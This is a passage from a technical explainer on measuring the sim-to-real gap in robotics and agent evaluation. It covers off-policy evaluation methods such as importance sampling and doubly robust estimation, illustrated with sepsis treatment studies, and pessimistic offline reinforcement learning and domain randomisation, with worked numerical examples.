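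Turning off sliding was justified whatever its effect on the correlation, because real robots stop at walls. The case for removing movement error is weaker because real motors are imprecise. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of this imprecision was wrong. A fairer test would use some policies to choose the settings and others to calculate the correlation, ideally in another room. The correlation also depends on the quality of the copy. It fell by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces.

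### Six homes

Two years later, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested robots on a harder task. A robot entered a home it had never seen and had to find an object such as a couch or a toilet. They compared three systems over 60 searches in six homes:

- An end-to-end system used one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements.
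- A modular system first labelled the objects in each image and drew them on an overhead map. A learned policy then used the map to choose where to search, and ordinary path planning did the driving.
- A classical system drew the same map but always went to the nearest unexplored area.

The end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes, while the modular system's rose from 81% to 90% and the classical system's from 78% to 80%. Gervet and colleagues attribute the fall to the difference between simulated and real images. An overhead map with a couch marked on it looks much the same in simulation as in a real home. As evidence, they report that an image-labelling network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation and 0.10 on real images. The modular system used a labelling network trained on real photographs.

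However, the 77% and 23% figures are for different policies. Gervet and colleagues built four versions of the end-to-end system and tested each one ten times in a real home and ten times in a scanned replica of it.

| System | Simulated benchmark | Replica of one home | Same home in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end 1: benchmark's camera settings | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end 2: robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
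| End-to-end 3: also labels objects with a network trained on real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| End-to-end 4: as 3, but without reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

The version they took to the six homes, version 4, scored 48% in simulation, so its gap is about 25 percentage points instead of 54. Version 1 scored 77% in simulation but failed all ten of its real runs. Both comparisons support the conclusion that these networks transferred badly, but no single policy fell from 77% to 23%.

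Across the four end-to-end versions, the correlation between scores in the replica and scores in the real home is about −0.9, so a team that chose the version with the best simulated score would have deployed one that never worked. Adding the modular and classical systems raises the correlation to about 0.4 and hides this negative relationship. Gervet and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulator, because version 4 did better in reality than version 3, but three successes in ten against one in ten is thin evidence.

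The modular system's rise from 81% to 90% could be chance, since 54 successes in 60 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 96%. The simulator originally counted only 67% of the modular system's searches as successes, because the robot often found a suitable object that nobody had labelled in the scan. Gervet and colleagues checked the failures by hand and counted these cases as successes, which raised the rate to 81%. The time limits also differed, at 500 steps in simulation and 200 in the homes.

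The modular system succeeded about as often in simulation as in real homes, but it failed for different reasons. In the homes, five of its six failures came from depth sensor errors caused by mirrors and television screens. The simulator assumed perfect depth measurements, and most failures there came from defects in the scans, such as objects too distorted to recognise or passages that had become too narrow. An engineer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problem.

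Later work shows that a modular design doesn't guarantee a small gap. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested a modular search system on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a university building. The robot found its target in 30 of 66 trials (45%), compared with 54% in simulation. Glass walls that the robot could not detect, blurred images and a short depth range probably all contributed.

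The trials were not matched, because the buildings differed and only the real test included small objects such as a whiteboard marker. Without the small objects, the real success rate is 25 in 48, or 52%, so the choice of targets may account for most of the gap. Chua and colleagues narrow the gap differently, by excluding seven trials in which the robot tried to walk through glass or entered a forbidden area. All seven were failures, so excluding them necessarily raised the success rate, although a customer would still count them.

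A map also protects a policy only if the mapping software is accurate, and the camera map Huang and colleagues made for their electric van was inaccurate.

### What a few real trials can establish

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for a two-wheeled robot on an indoor obstacle course. The robot had to weave between four poles, ride up a ramp at about 5 metres per second, jump a 1.2-metre gap, land on a staircase and balance to a stop. An external camera system tracked its position, so the test excluded errors in the robot's own perception. The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones.

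Eight successes in ten trials give a 95% interval of about 44% to 97% for the real success rate, so the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 55 percentage points. A gap of zero is unlikely, because if the true rate were 99%, fewer than one in 200 sets of ten trials would include two or more falls. More trials narrow the interval slowly. With 40 successes in 50 trials it would be 66% to 90%, and with 80 in 100 it would be 71% to 87%.

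The failures are more informative than the percentage. Both falls happened just after landing, when the robot can't correct a large sideways tilt. During development, Jenelten and colleagues also saw failures that never appeared in simulation. In one, the robot approached too slowly and its rear wheel struck the front edge of the stairs. The simulated robot could keep riding after this, but the real one burst tyres and broke its frame. The ten trials came after months of adjusting the training and the track to avoid such problems, so they don't measure how well a first attempt would transfer.

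A continuous measure can reveal a fault that the success rate misses. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) reports 210 simulated and 210 matched real trials of a small boat that collects floating waste. The trials covered 14 conditions, such as a weakened motor or an added load, with the same 15 goals in each. The boat reached every goal in 23 of the 28 sets of runs, so the success rates reveal little about the gap. With an extra load, however, the boat used about 15% more energy in reality than in simulation.

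The largest gap in success came from a policy whose training simulator left out a limit on how quickly the motor commands can change. It reached 14 of 15 goals in simulation and 11 of 15 on the water, a difference that could be due to chance. The turning data were much clearer evidence of a fault. In both environments, this policy turned the boat about 2.2 radians more than necessary, compared with 0.2 for the policy trained with the limit. The fault showed up in simulation because Batista and colleagues tested their policies in a second simulator before going out on the water.

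Batista and colleagues' formula for the gap averages the absolute difference between matched runs, so it can count random variation as a gap. If a robot succeeds at random half the time in two identical environments, its matched runs will disagree half the time, and the formula will give 0.5 when the true gap is zero. The gaps they report avoid this problem because they are differences between averages.

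Researchers can run many real trials in video games. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the autonomous Internet of Things (AIoT), networks of sensors and devices that make their own decisions. Its agent plays the game Breakout on another computer, watching the screen through a camera and sending key presses through an electronic keyboard. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1.

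An agent trained in simulation scored 11.6 in simulation and 0.02 on the physical set-up. With 100 games in each, the 95% intervals were 11.3 to 12.0 and 0.01 to 0.03, so the gap is clear. The camera alone was enough to cause it. The agent scored 0.01 when it saw the game through the camera and everything else stayed as in the simulator, including the pause for each decision. The camera image was slightly blurred, dimmer and distorted, which would hardly bother a person.

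The agent trained on the physical set-up scored 0.49 but was just as fragile. Its score fell to 0.02 when Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera image up by five pixels. It had learned from real data to play with one exact camera position. The intervals also cover only variation between individual games. Because the study trained one agent for each set-up, it doesn't show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

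### Learned simulators as evaluators

A learned model can also replace the real environment in these comparisons. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained networks to predict the next camera image from recent images and a robot's actions. A policy can act on these predicted images instead of real camera images. One person collected the training recordings for each real task in about six hours.

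The trials covered four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks, including grasping a mug and threading a rope through clips. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the learned simulator and in reality. Scores in the simulator correlated strongly with scores in reality on all four tasks, and were slightly higher on every task except pushing a T-shaped block.

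Wang and colleagues argue that this bias does little harm, because a policy that is much better in the simulator will probably be better in reality. That is reasonable for choosing between policies, but a forecast of real performance still requires measuring the bias and subtracting it. Including partly trained policies widens the range of scores, making a high correlation easier to get. With 20 starts for each policy, the test can't reliably tell two good policies apart.

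The conditions were also favourable. The starting arrangements resembled those in the simulator's training data, and the policies had learned from human demonstrations on the real robot. Because none of them had been trained to maximise their scores in the simulator, they had little opportunity to exploit its errors. The result may not hold for a reinforcement learning agent trained that way.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

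Badithela and colleagues use matched trials to correct a simulated score as well as to check it. Their method, SureSim, applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. The engineer draws a random sample of situations from those the robot will face, tests $n$ of them both in reality and in simulation, and simulates another $N$. If $Y_i$ is the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

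$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average of the extra simulated runs. The second is the average correction from the matched runs, which is the sim-to-real gap with its sign reversed. For example, if the delivery robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 extra simulated runs, and in 50 matched runs it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality, the estimate is $0.90 + (0.70 - 0.88) = 0.72$.

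The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, because any constant error in $f$ appears in both terms and cancels. This depends on choosing the matched situations at random. If the staff run the real trials only on dry days, the correction will be wrong for wet ones.

A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier. In the example, the 50 real runs alone would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the robot fails in reality in nine situations where it succeeds in simulation, and the other 41 outcomes agree. The combined estimate then has a standard error of 5.5 points, and matching that precision without the simulator would take about 69 real runs. The success rates would be the same if the robot succeeded only in simulation in 14 situations and only in reality in 5, but the standard error would then be 8.4 points, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

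The correction depends on how well the simulator predicts which individual runs will fail, and a simulator can rank policies perfectly without predicting this. In the home that Gervet and colleagues replicated, the modular system failed two of ten searches in the simulated replica and one of the same ten in the real home, apparently a different one. If so, a correction based on these searches would have been noisier than the real results alone, even though the success rates differed by only 10 points.

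In tests with robot arms, SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach similar precision. Badithela and colleagues also report a case in which the gap was too large for the simulator to help. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials and don't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction, with simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones. Closely related corrections, known as control variates, can also reduce noise during training.

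The guarantee applies to a policy that the engineer has already chosen. An engineer who uses the corrected scores to pick the best of 100 policies needs a fresh set of matched trials for the winner.

### Simulated users

Developers of language-model agents face the same problem when a second language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline and shop requests and a program checks whether the final database is correct. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same, had 451 people play the customer, and compared the results with those of 31 simulated users.

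The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course without complaining when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the service too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating it by 18% of the scale. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

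Zhou and colleagues measured the error in success rates by sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaging the absolute difference between simulated and human results across the levels. Among 16 of the simulated users, the error ranged from 0.096 for GPT-4o to 0.220 for HumanLike-7B, a model built to imitate people. The same calculation between separate groups of people gave 0.081, so GPT-4o's error is only slightly larger than the variation between groups, while HumanLike-7B's is well above it. Robotics teams could make the same check by repeating their real trials on another day and treating the difference between the two sets of results as the smallest gap they can detect.

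The people in this study were also acting as customers. They followed written instructions about what the customer wanted and had no real flight at stake. Real customers may be less patient or less clear, so the full gap could be larger.

The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's score a lot. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4.5 played the customer. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake a difference of that size for a change in the agent.

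## Estimating and learning from logged data

Matched trials need a simulator and some real runs. A hospital often has no simulator it can trust, and it can't try an untested treatment policy on patients just to measure the survival rate. It does have a log of past treatments and their results. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such a log, collected under a different policy, to estimate the reward a new policy would receive.

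### Importance sampling

Suppose a log holds 100 one-step decisions. The operators chose action A 90 times, with a mean reward of 1, and action B 10 times, with a mean reward of 3. The raw average is 1.2, which is an estimate of the operators' own policy. To evaluate a policy that always chooses B, *importance sampling* multiplies each reward by the new policy's probability of the logged action, divided by the old policy's. The weight is 0/0.9 = 0 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B, so the estimate is

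$$\frac{90 \times 0 \times 1 + 10 \times 10 \times 3}{100} = 3$$

In a run of several steps, the ratios multiply. If $\mu$ is the policy that recorded the log, $\pi$ the new policy and $G_i$ the return of run $i$, then

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Now suppose B earns only 2 in deployment. The estimate stays at 3, because the weights correct for how often the operators chose B, not for a change in what B earns. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) describes the usual estimators as giving the value a policy would have had in the past, which predicts its future value only if nothing changes.

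Importance sampling is unbiased if the environment stays the same, the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and the engineer knows those chances. The log must also record everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. Suppose B earns 3 on dry days and 1 on wet ones, and the operators chose it only on dry days. If dry and wet days are equally common, a policy that always chooses B earns 2 on average, but if the log leaves out the weather, the estimate is 3. Jiang and Li (2015) add in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the engineer must not evaluate a policy on the same records used to learn it.

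Even when all this holds, the estimate is noisy. Another log from the same operators might contain 7 or 13 uses of B, and the estimate would then be 2.1 or 3.9 even if B earned exactly 3 every time. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs, which gives 3 in both cases. This estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

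### Long runs and effective sample size

Suppose the new policy chooses B 90% of the time and the operators chose it 10% of the time. Each use of B then has a ratio of 9, and a ten-step run that chose B every time has a weight of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The new policy would produce such a run 35% of the time, but the operators would produce one only once in ten billion runs. A typical logged run, with one B and nine As, has a weight of about 1 in 43 million. With positive rewards, nearly every log of realistic size therefore gives an estimate close to zero. The estimator is still unbiased because extremely rare logs give enormous estimates that offset the low ones.

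Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) explain in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that no estimator can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions. If the log has few enough states that each one recurs often, the engineer can avoid it by weighting each reward according to how often the two policies visit its state, instead of multiplying ratios along the run. The squared error of such estimators grows only with the square or cube of the number of steps.

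The *effective sample size* shows how much of a log an estimate really uses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one run has nearly all the weight. In the one-step example it is $100^2/1000 = 10$, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as an average over ten decisions made by the new policy. The 100 ledge runs that the engineer reweighted for an equal mix of wet and dry days have an effective sample size of 36.

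A small effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a large one doesn't show that the estimate is right. The operators' own policy has an effective sample size of 100 here, and it would still be 100 even if every reward changed the next day.

### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying ratios by learning a value function $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. It starts from an arbitrary guess and refits the function in rounds. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives the loss that each round minimises, which over the logged steps is

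$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\Big)^2$$

For the next state, this method uses the value of the actions the policy would take, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value, so this method avoids the overestimate that comes from taking a maximum. The final estimate averages $Q$ over the starting states and the policy's first actions.

The log must still cover what the new policy does. The function must also be able to represent any targets computed from its own previous values, a condition called Bellman completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) warns that without this condition, the method can diverge even with unlimited data, exact fitting and a function that can represent the true values.

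A standard example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and the log covers both equally. The function used to estimate these values has one adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the states the values $\theta$ and $2\theta$, so it is correct when $\theta = 0$. Each round of fitting uses $2\gamma\theta$ as the target for both states, but the function can't give them equal values unless both are zero. The best fit multiplies $\theta$ by $1.2\gamma$. At a discount of 0.99, $\theta$ grows from 1 to about 5,500 after 50 rounds.

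Divergence is easy to notice. Jiang and Li point out that if the function can't represent the true values, the estimate may instead converge to a wrong value. This failure is harder to notice, and the size of the error generally can't be determined from the log.

### Doubly robust estimation

Jiang and Li combine the two methods. Working backwards from the end of each logged run, with $D_{H+1} = 0$, they calculate

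$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for step $t$, $\hat Q$ is a value function learned from separate data and $\hat V$ is its average over the new policy's actions. The average of $D_1$ over all runs is the estimate. Like SureSim, the method starts with a prediction and adds a correction from real data.

Suppose $\hat Q$ predicts a value of 2.5 for B instead of 3. The reward for each of the ten logged uses of B exceeds this prediction by 0.5, and each use has a weight of 10, so the estimate is $2.5 + (10 \times 10 \times 0.5)/100 = 3$. If the log had 7 or 13 uses of B, the estimate would be 2.85 or 3.15, compared with 2.1 or 3.9 for plain importance sampling.

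The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the weights or $\hat Q$ is right. If the engineer wrongly believes that the operators chose B 20% of the time, B's weight is 5 and plain importance sampling gives 1.5, but the doubly robust estimate is still 3 if $\hat Q$ is correct. If $\hat Q$ is also wrong, at 2.5, the doubly robust estimate is 2.75.

The main weakness is that the ratios still multiply over a long run. Jiang and Li show that if rewards or transitions are very random, the variance can be large even with a perfect $\hat Q$. A change in the environment also affects this method as much as the other two. If B's reward falls to 2 after the log ends, all three methods still give 3.

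### The sepsis policies

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about doses. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested how well logged data could resolve this disagreement. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Treatment was represented as one of 25 dose combinations every four hours, and the reward was +100 for survival or −100 for death. They trained a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the rest, and repeated this procedure for a total of 50 runs.

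On average, the learned policy matched every decision the doctors made for only 25 of the 3,855 test patients. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. It counts every patient with a weight above zero, so the formula given earlier would give the same number or a smaller one. The matching stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 decisions instead of 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. If 5 of the 25 patients had died, the policy's true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%, so the result would not be evidence that it improves on the doctors' 21%.

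The estimates had large biases too. A policy of never giving either treatment scored best under one weighted estimator, because only patients who received neither treatment had any weight, and they were less ill to begin with. An estimate from a learned model was much less noisy but far too optimistic. The model gave values of up to about 70, although a value of 50 already implied that every patient would survive, and the doctors' policy had a value of about 30. A weighted doubly robust estimator inherited some of this optimism because it used the model.

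The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, published in 2018. Using their own version of the data, critics found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that such a score reflects healthier patients, but denied that their policy benefited in the same way, since it gave higher vasopressor doses than the doctors on average. This is a fair answer to that criticism, but it doesn't show that the log covers the policy's whole course of treatment.

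Komorowski and colleagues excluded rare treatments, and in 513 of the model's 750 states, doctors gave the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This is reasonable coverage for one decision, but if doctors give each recommended treatment 5% of the time, only about one patient in 160,000 will receive four recommended treatments in a row. The model predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the actual rate of 22.5%, but it may not be as accurate for a different policy. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

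The problem also occurs outside sepsis. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274, and concludes that these are too small to judge its policy for dosing the sedative. More records may not help. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* points out that extra patients increase the effective sample size only if some of them received the treatments that the new policy would choose.

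Unrecorded causes are harder to detect than weak coverage. Rhee could correct for stroke severity because the records included it. Where severity is missing, treatment can look harmful because sicker patients receive more of it. No statistical test can confirm that a log contains every such cause, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking doctors what information they act on.

A learning algorithm can also lose information that the log contains. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and used the groups as states. Repeating the sorting from a different random start changed about three quarters of the recommended treatments. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) shows that a coarse state can cause errors that remain even with unlimited data, while a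 detailed one makes it easier to overfit a small log.

If an unrecorded cause is likely, an engineer can still assume a limit on its influence and calculate the range of values the policy could have. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting more data when that range is wide. For the policy that always chooses B, a range from 2 to 3 would be more useful than a precise estimate of 3.

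### Why missing actions look good

Learning a policy from a log is harder than evaluating one, because the algorithm searches for actions with high estimated values. If the log never shows an action in some state, the algorithm has to extrapolate its value there from other states and actions. An offline agent never tries the action, so it doesn't correct any overestimate and builds its policy on the error. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, note that this overestimation can occur even when the log comes from an optimal policy, because such a log doesn't show the results of bad actions.

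In the sepsis records, nearly all the sickest patients received aggressive treatment, and many died. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for such patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the sickest patients survive with treatment and 95% of mildly ill patients survive without it. A network trained without examples of very sick patients going untreated might extrapolate an 80% survival rate for them. The algorithm would then select no treatment, and the log would contain no outcomes against which to check that estimate.

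### Pessimism

An agent that can explore may benefit from overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. Luo and colleagues describe R-MAX, an algorithm that gives these actions the highest possible reward so that the agent will try them. Offline algorithms often lower the value of whatever the log covers poorly instead.

MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), which Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the policy in a learned model but changes the reward to

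$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about an action and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm the model's error can do, the policy's penalised return is no higher than its real return. In practice, MOPO trains several networks that each predict a range of next states and uses the widest range as $u$. This is a reasonable warning signal, but it is not a guaranteed limit on the error.

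Suppose the delivery robot's log contains no steps on the ledge, and the learned model estimates a slip rate of 0.01 there. The model then predicts a value 11.8 higher for the ledge than for the safe route, with an average of 9.56 steps on the ledge. A penalty of more than 1.23 per step makes the robot choose the safe route, but it would take a penalty of about 6.1 per step to lower the ledge's predicted value to its true value of 3.7. If the estimate of 0.01 is correct, either penalty lowers the robot's expected return by 11.8 per run.

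Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in the same year, works without a model of the environment. It minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_{\text{log}})\big]\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a_{\text{log}})-y\big)^2\right]$$

where the averages are over the log, $a_{\text{log}}$ is the logged action and $y$ is the usual Q-learning target. The logarithm is close to the highest value in each state, so reducing it lowers whichever action looks best. Subtracting the average value of the logged actions protects them. An action that looks good but is rare in the log therefore loses value.

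The one-step example shows how this can go wrong. With $\alpha = 0$, the learned values are 1 for A and 3 for B. At $\alpha = 0.45$, both are 1.2. Above that, A has the higher value, so the agent copies the operators' usual choice and earns 1 instead of 3. A hundred times as much data in the same proportions would not change this at the same $\alpha$, because the formula depends on each action's share of the log rather than its count. An engineer with a large log should therefore use a smaller $\alpha$, but choosing the right value requires a reliable way to evaluate the resulting policies.

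Pessimism works best when the log covers everything a good policy would do, even if it omits much else. Yin and colleagues treat coverage of one optimal policy as the weakest condition that lets an algorithm accurately learn the best achievable value. If good actions are missing from the log, a pessimistic agent won't find them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that imitating the records in sepsis care ignores outcomes, while maximising value leads towards treatments that can't be verified from the records.

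Pessimism also doesn't protect against errors in well-covered data. If the log comes entirely from dry days, MOPO's networks can all confidently predict safe steps on a ledge that will be wet in deployment. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges the same limit for its steroid policy. Conservative Q-learning reduces the overestimation of rare treatments, but it doesn't remove the bias from doctors giving different treatments to different kinds of patients.

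### When deployment differs from the log

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested a mismatch that most medical studies create. Doctors act at irregular times, but researchers usually group the records into fixed intervals. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, 43 had changed the timing in some such way, and 45 evaluated their policies using only past data. In real intensive-care records, a high glucose reading and the insulin increase it prompted often fell in the same interval. When they did, grouping made the insulin seem to come before the reading more than 70% of the time.

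Frost and colleagues measured the effect on policies in a simulator of 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, where they could compare forecasts with actual results. They trained agents on the original log and on regrouped versions, then deployed them with irregular timing. With four-hour intervals, the length both sepsis projects used, every agent, including one trained by conservative Q-learning, did worse than the policy that had recorded the log. On the grouped data, fitted Q evaluation had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved. Its forecasts on the original log were fairly accurate, so regrouping probably caused most of the error. The time between decisions was random in the simulator, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the effect could be larger or smaller in hospitals.

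Recent theory treats a changed environment as a separate source of error. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) bounds how far a policy's return can fall between an old environment and a new one. One term in the bound depends on how much the policy differs from the one that recorded the log, and another on how much the transition probabilities have changed. An engineer can estimate the first term from the log, but the second requires data from the new environment. The bound on evaluation error in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) also has a term for distribution shift, which does not shrink as the log grows.

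*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make policies easier to evaluate by training each one together with a network that predicts its return from a short assessment. In one navigation task, the assessment took place in an open field, while the deployment environment had obstacles and steps half as long. The network's average error was 1.65, which was lower than that of any off-policy estimator in the comparison but still large relative to the policy's return of about −4.8. The network also has to learn how behaviour in the open field relates to returns in deployment, so the method doesn't help someone who has only an old log.

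### How well the estimators rank policies

An inaccurate estimator can still be useful if it ranks policies correctly. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a study in which the rankings from fitted Q evaluation were good enough to choose training settings, and a comparison of 33 methods in which fitted Q evaluation was surprisingly accurate. It also came first in a 2021 benchmark with neural networks, according to *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021).

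However, no method is best for every set of policies. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared importance weighting with direct reward prediction on one-step decisions. The method that chose better policies from a set of three candidates did worse with a set of seven.

For some comparisons between policies, the log lacks the data that any estimator would need. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from hospital records. Of the possible combinations of its 713 patient states and 25 treatments, only 13% appear in the records more than 20 times. For the rest, the developers had to assume an outcome. By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common ones in the same state. Another option makes it always fatal. Under the default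 rule, a policy that chooses treatments at random and the doctors' own policy both have a survival rate of 78%. Under the fatal rule, the rates are 1% for the random policy and 42% for the doctors' policy.

Alif and colleagues use these two rules to bound a policy's value. The fatal rule gives the lower bound, and the default gives the upper bound, assuming rare treatments are no better than common ones. One policy is certainly better than another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. This was true of 46.3% of the pairs in which at least one policy uses rare treatments. Without the assumption about rare treatments, the upper bounds are higher and the share falls to 6.6%.

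The best policy that uses only common treatments has a survival rate of 87.5% on the benchmark under either rule. It isn't certain to beat the doctors, whose rate could be as high as 89.2% if the rare treatments they gave worked extremely well, which is unlikely but can't be ruled out from the data. The benchmark also can't be used to measure what a pessimistic agent loses by avoiding rare treatments, because under both rules a rare treatment is never better than the best common one.

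Alif and colleagues also tested their method on simulators where they knew the true values. On a sepsis simulator, none of the 152,237 comparisons that looked certain was wrong when they used the exact transition probabilities for common treatments. When they estimated those probabilities from a log, as a hospital would have to, about one in ten such comparisons was wrong.

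## Training for uncertain environment parameters

An engineer can usually estimate only a range of plausible values for each environment parameter from a log or a few test drives. The engineer can train a policy over that whole range instead of a single value, but must then choose a rule for combining the returns from simulators with different parameter values into a single score. Common choices are the average return over all the simulators, the average over the worst-performing ones, and the return in the single worst one.

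### The average over a range

*Domain randomisation* maximises the average. If $\xi$ stands for the environment parameters and $\nu$ for the distribution the engineer draws them from, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right] \;\approx\; \max_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\xi_i)$$

The training program draws new parameters, simulates some runs with them, and updates the policy as usual. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so any algorithm that improves a policy by gradient steps can optimise this average without modification. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea to at least 1995, when researchers added noise to simulated sensors and motors so that a learner could not rely on fine details of the simulator.

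Suppose the delivery robot trains with slip rates of 0.01 and 0.05, each equally likely. The ledge then earns 32.7 on average, so the agent learns to take the safe route, which always earns 50. It would learn to take the ledge only if the engineer gave the lower rate a probability of about 80% or more.

When the agent trains on slip rates of 0.005 and 0.02, the ledge averages 57.9 and the agent takes it. If the true rate is 0.05, the robot earns 3.7, about 54 less than forecast and the same as after training at the single rate of 0.01. Training on two rates instead of one does not help here because both are far below the true rate.

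### The average over the worst cases

An engineer who cares more about bad outcomes can average over only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the simulators:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi,\xi) \,\middle|\, J(\pi,\xi) \le q_\varepsilon(\pi)\right]$$

where $q_\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the simulators. Financial analysts call this quantity the conditional value at risk. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

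Suppose the slip rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.02. The ledge averages 57.6 over the whole range but 47.5 over the worst fifth, where the slip rate is above 0.017. A robot trained on the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range takes the safe route if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.4 and the ledge if it is above.

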